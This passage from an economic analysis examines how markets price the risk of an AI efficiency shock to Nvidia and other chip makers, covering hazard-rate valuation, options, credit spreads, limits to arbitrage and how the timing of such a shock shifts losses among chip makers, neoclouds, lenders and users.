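If investors require a 10% return and profits grow 6% a year, the price is 1/0.04, or 25 times profits. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year of an event that would destroy 60% of the value. The average loss is 3% a year, which is added to the 4%, so the price falls to 1/0.07, or 14.3 times profits. That is 43% lower, even though the event will probably not happen within ten years.

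| Chance of the event per year | Chance within five years | Price ÷ profit if it destroys 30% of value | Price ÷ profit if it destroys 60% of value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 1% | 5% | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| 2% | 10% | 21.7 | 19.2 |
| 5% | 23% | 18.2 | 14.3 |
| 10% | 41% | 14.3 | 10 |

Under the formula, a small rise in the perceived odds of an efficiency shock could justify Nvidia's 17% fall in January 2025. A 17% fall takes a multiple of 25 down to 20.75, which implies that hL is 0.82%. If the shock would destroy 60% of the value, investors' estimate of the hazard rate needs to rise only from zero to about 1.4% a year, which amounts to about a 13% chance of a shock within ten years.

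Shares that are expensive relative to profits are more sensitive to a small risk than cheap ones, because most of their price comes from profits many years away and the event has more time to happen before those profits arrive. Nvidia's shares now cost 13 times profits, and the same 17% fall would take a rise in the hazard rate of about 2.6 percentage points, nearly twice the rise needed when the shares were more expensive.

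For the same reason, delaying the risk raises the share price only slightly. The current shortage protects chip makers from an efficiency shock for now, so suppose the hazard rate is zero for three years and 5% after that. The price would be 15.4 times profits, compared with 14.3 if the risk started immediately.

The formula can also convert a share price into an implied probability of a large loss. If Nvidia's multiple would be 25 without any such risk, a multiple of 13 implies an average loss of 3.7% a year. That is equivalent to a 6% chance each year of losing 60%, or about a 27% chance within five years. But if Nvidia's profits can grow only 4% a year, the multiple without risk is 16.7 and the implied yearly chance is about 3%. Both probabilities cover everything that could ruin Nvidia's business, including weak demand for AI, export controls and rival chips, so an efficiency shock can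 account for only part of either.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The share price alone doesn't show whether investors fear a larger, less likely loss or a smaller, more likely one. In the table, a 5% chance of losing 60% and a 10% chance of losing 30% both give a multiple of 14.3.

Small changes in the other inputs matter as much as the risk itself. If investors lower their estimate of long-run growth from 6% to 5%, the multiple falls from 25 to 20 even if they expect no disaster. A one-point rise in interest rates has the same effect. Ten-year yields of about 5%, and the rate rise that traders expected from the Federal Reserve within days, are therefore a serious alternative explanation for cheap chip stocks.

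The formula also lets the event recur, each time destroying 60% of whatever is left. An efficiency shock that cuts profits by 60% only once, after which growth resumes, does less damage. The company would then be worth 10 times its old profits after the event, and a 5% hazard rate would give a multiple of 16.7 today instead of 14.3. The hazard rate needed for a 17% fall hardly changes, at about 1.6%.

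In this version, the shares stay at 16.7 times profits until the event and then drop 40%, because nobody knows the date in advance. If everybody knew that the event would happen in exactly five years, the shares would cost about 12.5 times profits today and slide gradually to 10, with no crash on the day.

The formula also counts only bad surprises. A new method could just as well make AI so much more useful that spending on chips rises. If there were an equal chance each year of an event that added 60% to the value, the two effects would cancel and the multiple would be 25 again. Someone who believes in the Jevons paradox should assume roughly this.

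The formula gives a dollar lost in a crash the same weight as any other dollar, but most people don't. Chip makers are about a fifth of the main US share index, so a collapse in their value would come when many investors were also losing money elsewhere. Investors will therefore want compensation for more than the average loss, which pushes chip share prices down further even if the odds of a collapse stay the same.

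### What options and borrowing costs reveal

Options come closer to a direct price for a crash. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. Suppose a trader buys a one-year put on Nvidia with a strike of $70, about half the December share price, and sells one with a strike of $69. The pair pays $1 if the shares end the year below $69 and nothing if they end above $70. If the pair costs 6 cents, the simplest reading, leaving interest aside, is that there is a 6% chance the shares will end the year at about half their December price or less.

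The true chance is probably lower. A dollar is worth more in a crash, when the buyer's other investments have fallen and perhaps their job is at risk. For the same reason, people pay more for fire insurance than their house's average fire losses. If buyers value a dollar in a crash twice as highly as a dollar in normal times, a 3% chance is enough to make the pair cost 6 cents. The price depends on both the probability of a crash and the extra value buyers place on money in one, and we can't separate the two using that price alone.

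Option prices, unlike the share price, show whether investors fear a rare disaster or frequent smaller losses. Puts with a strike far below the current share price pay only after a very large fall, so they cost more relative to puts with strikes closer to the current price when investors fear a disaster. But most options last less than a year or two, so a shock that investors expect around 2030 would hardly affect their prices. Option prices also don't show the cause of a feared fall, since a put on Nvidia pays the same whether the share price halves because of a new algorithm or an accounting scandal.

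Option prices have a mixed record as warnings of a crash. In *The Crash of '87: Was It Expected?* (1991), David Bates examined options on American share-index futures before the crash of October 1987, when the market lost about a fifth of its value in a day. He found that puts became unusually expensive during the year before the crash, and that investors seemed to expect one until about August. But he found no strong sign of fear in the last two months before it happened.

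Borrowing costs reflect risk in a similar way. Lenders charge a company more than they charge the government to make up for the chance of not being repaid. The extra interest roughly equals the yearly chance of default times the share of the loan the lender would lose, which is hL again. In December 2025, when Oracle was borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, insuring its debt cost about 1.3% of the debt a year. Lenders usually assume they would lose 60% in a default, so this price implies a default chance of about 2% a year.

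Actual defaults are much rarer than such prices imply. John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White found in *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (2005) that bond prices for companies rated Baa, the lowest investment grade, implied defaults of about 2.4% a year, while only about 0.5% a year had defaulted. If the same ratio of about five applied to Oracle, which had a similar rating, its real chance of default was closer to 0.4% a year. Part of the gap compensates investors for the risk of many companies defaulting together, and part for holding bonds that are hard to sell.

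In the last weeks of 2026, credit investors were clearly worried about AI companies, but apparently not about efficiency. S&P Global Ratings put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade in late November because it was concerned about weak oversight by the company's managers and board. SemiAnalysis expected owners of data centres without a hyperscaler tenant to buy fewer chips as lenders grew more cautious about those data centres.

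Share prices of heavily indebted companies carry some of the same information, because shareholders take losses before lenders do. On 4 December CoreWeave fell 12% during trading, while Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8%. Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years. Investors were reacting to OpenAI's disappointing revenue, so they were probably worried about whether AI customers could pay their bills. An efficiency shock would threaten the same borrowers, so it might move prices in much the same way at first.

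### Why a known risk can stay underpriced

If many investors know that chip stocks are too expensive, they should sell until the price is right. An investor who doesn't own the shares can sell them short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But if the price rises first, the short seller loses money, and the possible loss has no limit.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, warned in January 2025 that Nvidia could soon take a serious hit. The next day, when its shares were down more than 10% before the market opened, he recalled in *Nvidia could soon take a serious hit, too* the old saying that a market can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent, and added that "today might be the day." Nvidia's shares did fall sharply that day.

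Suppose a reader took that as a sign of things to come and sold Nvidia short at that day's close of $118.42. When the shares reached $94 in April, the reader would have been 21% ahead. At the record of about $250 in October 2026, the reader would have lost about 111% of the sale price. In early December, after Nvidia had fallen almost 45% from that record, the reader would still have been 17% behind. Long before then, the broker would have demanded more money to cover the losses and closed the position if the reader didn't provide it.

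Marcus had warned of a fall, and one came. He gave no advice on how long to hold a bet against Nvidia, though that mattered most to anyone who made one.

Professional investors have the same problem, as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). They mostly manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by results. Suppose a fund with $100 million sells short $50 million of overpriced shares, and the price rises 40%. The fund loses $20 million, and clients who see only the loss withdraw another $20 million. The bet is now more attractive because the shares are more overpriced, but the fund has less money to make it with. It may even have to buy shares back, which pushes the price further above its true value. The paper's model starts with a price that is too low instead of too high, but the logic is the same.

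This happened to Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge funds of the 1990s, which refused to join the boom in technology shares. Its assets fell from more than $20 billion in 1998 to about $6 billion as it lost money and clients left. In March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, Robertson announced that he was closing the fund.

Other investors can see the overpricing and buy anyway. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier modelled a market in which investors discover one after another that a share is overpriced. Each knows that others will find out too, but can't tell whether they are among the first or the last. No single investor has enough money to burst the bubble, so it bursts only once enough of them have sold. Someone who sells early misses the rest of the rise, so it pays to hold on for a while, and the price stays too high even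 after everyone knows the share is overpriced.

An investor deciding whether to hold the shares compares the hazard rate, the chance of a crash in the coming month, with the extra return from holding them for that month. Suppose the shares rise 3% a month while the boom lasts, government bonds pay 0.4% a month, and a crash would cut the share price by 60%. Holding the shares has the higher expected return unless the monthly chance of a crash is above about 4%, or nearly 40% a year. An investor could put the chance of a crash within three years at two in three and still rationally hold the shares this month.

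Abreu and Brunnermeier's model also fits the late reactions of January 2025 and March 2026. In the model, a news event can set off a crash even when it contains no new information, because everyone can treat it as a signal to sell at the same time. If the selling isn't enough to burst the bubble, the price recovers and the remaining investors gain confidence. Nvidia's and Micron's recoveries are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with the shares not having been overpriced.

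There is also evidence that professional investors ride bubbles in practice. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) that hedge funds held large positions in technology shares in the late 1990s and cut many of these holdings before prices collapsed.

Buying put options avoids unlimited losses, but because the date is unknown, the buyer has to keep paying for new ones. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, there is an even chance that the event will take more than 13 years to happen. Someone who buys the 6-cent pair every year, when the true chance is 3%, pays twice what they get back on average. Most buyers would give up well before the crash.

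### The case that prices already include the risk

Many economists would say that chip stocks are not mispriced. Efficiency gains are public knowledge, and chip buyers such as Meta plan on them. A fund that found chip stocks badly overpriced could make a lot of money, and thousands of funds are looking for such errors. Betting against Nvidia is also much easier than betting against the obscure companies whose shares are often mispriced, because Nvidia's shares are easy to borrow and its options trade in huge numbers.

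The December price supports this view and suggests that investors can doubt a chip maker's optimism. The price is far below what Nvidia's forecast would justify if investors expected the forecast profits to last. In August, analysts had also expected much less growth than Nvidia did.

Years of large gains don't prove that investors ignored the risk, either. In the formula, a shareholder who accepts a 5% yearly chance of losing 60% earns 13% in every year without the event. The three points above the required return compensate the shareholder for the risk. Someone who studied only the years before the event would see the extra return but not the loss, and would wrongly conclude that investors hadn't priced the risk.

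On the other hand, if the market had priced an efficiency shock properly, shares would not have taken eleven months to react to TurboQuant. The price also fell from 28 times profits to 13 in two months, and nothing about AI efficiency changed nearly that much. Scandal, interest rates and doubts about laboratories' revenue account for most of the fall. The October price probably included very little risk of any kind, and the December price probably includes a good deal, mostly unrelated to efficiency. That would still cushion shareholders against an efficiency shock, because expected growth that has already been taken out of the price can't be taken out again, whatever the cause.

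Shares can fall sharply even when investors have priced a risk correctly. If a 5% chance each year of a 60% loss makes 14.3 times profits a fair price, the shares would still fall 60% when the event came. A fair price means only that buyers, on average, earn enough in the other years to make up for the loss.

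## Who gains and who loses, and how does the date of the shift change that?

An efficiency shock would move income from the companies that sell compute to the companies and people who use AI. Chip makers' shareholders would lose more the sooner it came. Neoclouds and their lenders would lose most if it came just after the planned data centres open, when the neoclouds owe the most and have earned the least from their chips.

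### The companies that make the hardware

Nvidia and AMD would lose orders and would probably have to cut prices too, which would hurt them more than an equal percentage drop in units sold. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia spends $25 to make products it sells for $100. If it sells 20% fewer, its gross profit falls 20%, from $75 to $60. If it sells the same number at prices 20% lower, its gross profit falls 27%, to $55. It would also have to use, resell or cancel the $390 billion of supplies it has promised to buy. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, might lose less at first. Google has already paid to develop the TPU and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on it, so it has good reason to cut its Nvidia orders first.

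TSMC charges by the wafer, the disc of silicon from which it cuts chips, so it doesn't directly lose money when accelerators get cheaper. That would protect it in the kind of downturn SemiAnalysis now forecasts for 2030, in which spending falls much further than the volume of silicon. An efficiency shock would instead reduce the number of chips, so TSMC would lose sales along with Nvidia. It could switch some production to phone and PC processors, but weaker AI demand wouldn't make phone makers need more of them. A half-empty factory also costs nearly as much to run as a full one. TSMC recently reported 41% revenue growth on AI demand, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026), so it has a lot of new business to lose.

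For memory makers, the effect depends on what the new method saves. If it skips calculations but keeps the whole model in memory, HBM makers would sell about as much per accelerator, but for fewer accelerators. They could move factory lines back to ordinary DRAM, but a line can make roughly three times as many gigabytes of it as of HBM, so prices would fall for phone and PC memory too. Flash makers are less exposed, because people would still need to store their documents and models even if AI needed less calculation. Their main risk is a method that shrinks the caches operators keep on flash, which was the worry when memory stocks diverged in March 2026.

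### The companies that own or rent the chips

A shock would help hyperscalers as buyers of compute and hurt them as sellers. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) cites a research firm's projection that capital spending will take nearly all of their operating cash flow this year. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta cut their planned spending of about $730 billion by a third, they would free about $240 billion a year, nearly four times the cash they had left over in the past twelve months.

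Cloud companies would earn less from renting out the chips they already have, and the cost of those chips would still reduce their reported profits for years. Meta uses most of its computing for its own services, so it could keep most of its savings from more efficient AI. Amazon rents much of its computing to customers, who would expect lower prices.

Neoclouds have the same problem, with less cash and more debt. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips that will last five years. It borrows $80 million of that at 10% interest and repays it in five equal annual instalments of $21.1 million. To earn 10% on the chips, it needs $26.4 million a year in rental income after running costs. If that income falls by 60%, to $10.6 million, it covers only half of each instalment.

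Long contracts can postpone this. CoreWeave's customers mostly sign up for several years and have to pay whether or not they use the chips. But a customer that could rent the same chips elsewhere for less than half the price would want to renegotiate, and a neocloud that depends on a few customers might have to agree.

Those customers include the AI laboratories, which have promised to buy compute years ahead. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, and it has committed about the same amount to compute for 2026. Suppose a method that every laboratory can copy cuts the compute per request to a third, and competition cuts prices to a third too. If customers then send twice as many requests, OpenAI's revenue falls to about $33 billion while its compute bill stays at $50 billion. It could use the spare compute for training, but it would need investors to pay for it. A laboratory that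 kept the method secret would do much better, because it could keep its prices and serve more customers with the same chips.

Many of these promises also connect the finances of several companies. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) review of 14 circular deals since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for promising $1.4 trillion of future revenue. If a laboratory couldn't keep its promise, the supplier would lose sales just as its shares in the laboratory lost value and the debt behind the deal became riskier.

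### Open models, users and countries short of chips

Developers of open models mostly gain. Lower training costs let them compete with companies that have far more money, and cheaper inference makes it easier for customers to run the models themselves. The effect on their profits is less clear. Anyone can host an open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of compute, and cheaper methods bring in new competitors. The Chinese laboratories that publish many of these models can still raise money, though. One of them, Z.AI, raised $5 billion in September 2026.

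The people and companies that use AI gain the most. They get lower prices, and some work that was too expensive becomes worth doing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) cautions that agents doing long, complex jobs may use so many tokens that most businesses can't afford them. An efficiency shock would remove much of that obstacle, but it would not help a company whose main problem is that it can't trust the AI's answers.

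Countries short of chips would be able to do more with the ones they have. Suppose one country has 10 units of compute, its rival has 100, and training a model of a given ability takes 50. Only the rival can train it, but if a new method cuts the requirement to 5, both can. The rival still has ten times as much compute and could use it to train something better, so the gap at the frontier may not close. But export controls would become much less effective at keeping that particular ability from other countries. DeepSeek provided a small early example when it trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules.

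Countries that sell chips would lose. Chip makers make up 29% of S&P's main South Korean index, so an efficiency shock would be a national problem there, even if Korean companies that use AI saved money. Taiwan is similarly exposed because it depends heavily on TSMC.

### What happened on 14 September 2026

Investors sorted some of these companies into winners and losers in September 2026, although the news was about safety. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. When US markets opened on Monday, the main chip index fell almost 6%, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Nvidia lost more than 3%, while AMD, Intel and Marvell lost 5 to 6%. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, but Amazon fell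 1.6%.

The chip index closed down 5.86%, and every company in it fell, according to 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI"减速"吓崩了谁？* (2026). Companies that supply chip factories fell more than Nvidia. Teradyne, which makes chip-testing machines, lost 13.3%, and the equipment makers Lam Research, ASML and Applied Materials each lost more than 7%. Chip makers buy these machines mainly to expand, so even a modest slowdown in chip sales can eliminate a large share of equipment orders.

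Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg why hyperscalers and chip makers might move in opposite directions. While AI keeps improving quickly, hyperscalers have to keep building. If progress slows, they can stop adding data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue keeps growing while their spending falls, leaving them more cash. Amazon did this after the pandemic, when it cut back on new warehouses and kept using the ones it had. Nvidia and CoreWeave would not benefit in this way, because they depend on continued construction.

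Technology analyst Dan Ives thought spending wasn't in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China wasn't slowing down anyway. His argument is reasonable for a slowdown by two laboratories, since their rivals would still need chips. It is weaker for an efficiency shock, because the rivals would probably have the new method too and could catch up with fewer chips than Ives was counting on.

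Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no lab had announced that it would stop training. No hyperscaler had cut its spending either, according to *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (Moadel, 2026). Investors were reacting to what buyers might do later.

Other bad news arrived the same day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel in the morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). High yields could explain part of the fall in chip stocks, but not the rise in Alphabet and Meta. OpenAI had also postponed selling its shares to the public until 2027, and one of its largest investors, Japan's SoftBank, fell 10.7%. Yet the S&P 500 lost only 0.5%, and more of its shares rose than fell, according to Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall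 Street holds steadier* (2026).

### Why a slowdown is only partly like an efficiency shock

Both a slowdown and an efficiency shock could leave buyers wanting fewer new chips. But a slowdown doesn't let existing chips do more work, so rents might fall only slightly as some training chips became available for other uses. After an efficiency shock, rents would fall much further unless use grew to match. Luria's hyperscalers could still save on construction, but they would earn less from what they had already built.

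If everybody had to slow down, the companies with the best models would keep their lead for longer, and customers would wait longer for better models. A cheaper method would instead help new competitors and lower prices for customers immediately. Hyperscalers would therefore probably do less well after an efficiency shock than they did on 14 September.

The DeepSeek fall of 27 January 2025 is a better guide here because the news was about efficiency. That day Alphabet lost about 4% and Microsoft about 2%, while Meta gained nearly 2%. Meta mostly uses its own computing rather than renting it out, so it had the most to gain from cheaper AI. Amazon, the largest cloud company, barely moved, so the split between Meta and the cloud companies isn't perfect. DeepSeek's app also competed directly with Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, which may have hurt Alphabet and Microsoft more than any worry about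 cloud rents.

### How much the date changes the loss

The hazard-rate formula averages over every date on which a shock might come. Fixing the date shows how much depends on it.

Suppose an asset pays 10 a year for ever, and investors want a 10% return. A payment one year away is worth 10/1.1 today, a payment two years away 10/1.1², and so on. All the payments together are worth 10/0.1, or 100. Now suppose a shock cuts the income by 60% after year t, so the owner loses 6 a year from then on. Those lost payments would be worth 60 on the day of the shock, and today they are worth

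loss = 60 / 1.1ᵗ

which is about 55 if the shock comes after one year, 37 after five and 23 after ten.

A share in a chip maker is roughly this kind of asset, but a chip is not, because it wears out or becomes obsolete. The table compares the share with a batch of chips that also costs 100 but earns 26.4 a year for five years, as the neocloud's chips did.

| Income falls 60% after | Loss on an asset that lasts for ever | Loss on chips that last five years |
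| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 55 | 46 |
| 3 years | 45 | 21 |
| 5 years | 37 | 0 |
| 10 years | 23 | 0 |

These are losses for somebody who owns the asset today and keeps it. If the shock surprised everyone, the lasting asset would fall from 100 to 40 that day, whether in year one or year ten. The long-term owner loses less from a late shock only because the asset has paid out 10 a year by then. Somebody who bought the day before would lose 60% either way.

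If AI use grows enough to absorb the saving, the income recovers. If income fell 60% after one year and returned to normal two years later, the loss on the lasting asset would shrink from 55 to about 9, but the loss on the five-year chips would shrink only from 46 to 25, because they would earn less for two of their five years. So a quick rebound in AI use would help chip makers' shareholders much more than it would help the owners of chips already in service. Those owners would also find out first whether a rebound was coming.

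### While chips are scarce

If the shock came now, the shortage would at first keep most chips in use and rents from falling. Chip makers' shareholders would lose the most, because most of the growth they expected wouldn't happen. Nvidia would still have to meet its supply commitments, and developers with half-built data centres would have sites that fewer tenants wanted.

Lenders are less exposed now than they will be in a few years. The five largest AI spenders, including Oracle, made up only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, according to the Bank of England. But they had sold more than 15% of the new debt by early May 2026, so lenders' exposure is growing quickly.

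If AI use grew enough to offset the efficiency gain while chips were still scarce, chip makers would lose few sales, but their shares could still fall sharply before that happened. The chip index lost 6.7% on 22 October over doubts that AI spending would pay off, even though Meta had just raised the bottom of its spending range, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026).

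### When the planned data centres have just opened

This is the worst date for lenders and neoclouds. In the neocloud example, a 60% fall in rents on opening day would leave the company owing $80 million on chips that could earn only $40 million in today's money. If rents fell three years later, the company would owe about $37 million on chips worth about $18 million. The chips would cover about half the loan in both cases, but the shortfall would be less than half as large if rents fell later.

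Many of the planned data centres will probably open in the next two or three years. Between December 2025 and June 2026, analysts' forecasts of the largest buyers' spending in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion to more than $1 trillion. The bank UBS was more cautious and expected growth in that spending to slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. If UBS is right, the industry could have a huge number of new chips just when most orders are for replacements and an efficiency gain can most easily cancel them.

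By then customers would already have paid chip makers for most of the equipment and would be left with the chips. Nvidia would still have some exposure, because it has guaranteed payments on the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease.

Lenders also face a longer-term risk from the buildings. Most AI debt so far has paid for the buildings and their power and cooling systems, and it often runs for more than ten years, according to the Bank of England. The chips inside may be out of date in half that time. If a shock left a tenant with more computing than it needed, the tenant might not replace the chips or renew the lease, and the lender would have a loan secured on a half-empty building designed for one purpose. JP Morgan estimates that the chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years, so lenders will probably hold much more of the risk on chips too.

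A rebound in use would help financially strong owners most. Hyperscalers could wait two years for it, but the neocloud in the example would fall about $10.6 million short each year. If it couldn't borrow that much, its lenders would take the chips and sell them cheaply. The buyer would then get most of the benefit of the rebound, as the buyers of the bankrupt fibre networks did.

### After the data centres have paid for themselves

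A shock does little harm to chip owners once the chips have earned back their cost. By then the neocloud has repaid its loan, and any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep is profit. Lenders who financed buildings with long loans could still lose money, but they would have collected years of repayments.

Chip makers would still lose sales if the shift came when owners were due to replace their chips, because an owner whose old chips can suddenly do twice the work may keep them for another year or two. By then, though, shareholders would have received several years of profits, and the share price would probably already reflect slower growth. If AI use grew enough to use up the saved capacity, owners would need both the old chips and new ones, which would be the best outcome for the whole industry.

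This date may be hard to reach because the industry builds its data centres in stages. If chips last five years and spending on them grows 60% a year, about 41% of the money spent on working chips was spent in the latest year. If spending stays level, the figure is 20%. So while the boom lasts, many chips will be far from paying for themselves, and only slower growth gives owners time to recover their costs. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named late profits as one way AI investment could threaten financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

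### The rest of the economy

AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, up from a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England. The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares, so American AI companies alone are roughly a quarter of the world market. A general loss of faith in AI would therefore be very dangerous. An efficiency shock would hit a smaller group of companies. If chip stocks fell 40% when they made up 19% of the index, as they did in June 2026, the index would lose about 7.6% directly. Gains at companies that use AI could offset some of that loss.

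Borrowing could make the fall larger. Hedge funds have increased their borrowing to buy shares by about 40% in a year, and have concentrated more of it in chip stocks. Small investors have put money into funds that multiply the daily moves of shares, and these funds have to sell when prices drop. A fund with $100 of investors' money that aims for three times the daily move of an index holds $300 of shares. If the index falls 10%, the shares are worth $270 and the investors' money falls to $70. To get back to three times, the fund has to sell $60 of shares that day, which adds to the selling by others.

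Households would lose through their pensions and savings. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November, though prices later partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Economists often estimate that American households spend two to four cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they permanently lose. At three cents, a permanent $4 trillion loss would cut spending by about $120 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of US GDP. The true effect would be smaller because foreigners own some of the shares, and the richest tenth of American households, who can more easily keep spending, own most of the rest.

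The Bank of England has modelled a much worse scenario, in which investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits. American shares fall 45% over six quarters, companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to governments', and UK output falls by 2.2%. The Bank concluded that British banks could withstand it. Falling share prices account for only about 36% of the lost output, while companies' higher borrowing costs account for about half. The damage from an efficiency shock would therefore depend a lot on whether it frightened lenders as well as shareholders.

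Lenders are more exposed every month. Hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of bonds this year, about 8% of all investment-grade bonds issued by companies. Their debts and other commitments, including leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, now exceed $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The Bank of England doesn't expect losses that large. Most hyperscalers are very profitable and could pay their debts even if the data centres earned much less than planned.

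The weaker borrowers are in the markets for high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue, and private credit, which is lending by funds outside the banking system. AI companies sold 41% of this year's new high-yield bonds in the United States, not counting bonds that replaced older debt. The OECD estimates that 34% of private credit went to AI investment in 2025, up from 9% in 2024. Outsiders find these deals hard to examine. Lower-rated borrowers linked to AI have already had to pay more to borrow.

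Trouble at these lenders could reach the banks that fund them. In the IMF's latest stress test, which isn't specific to AI, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets fell short of regulators' capital requirements, up from 18% a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu add that those banks' links to nonbank lenders are deepening. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", but found that recent swings in AI shares had done little damage to other markets.

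The economy would also lose some AI investment. AI capital expenditure is worth nearly 3% of US GDP, so cutting it by a third would reduce spending by nearly 1% of GDP. American output would fall by less, because most of the chips come from Asia and some of the data centres are abroad. Taiwan and South Korea would lose export orders.

The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world, so a drop in that investment could make borrowing cheaper for governments, home buyers and other businesses. Many governments with large debts are also counting on AI to raise economic growth. An efficiency shock might bring that growth sooner, because AI would work as well as before and cost less. If chip stocks fell because investors decided that AI didn't work well enough, that growth would look less likely.
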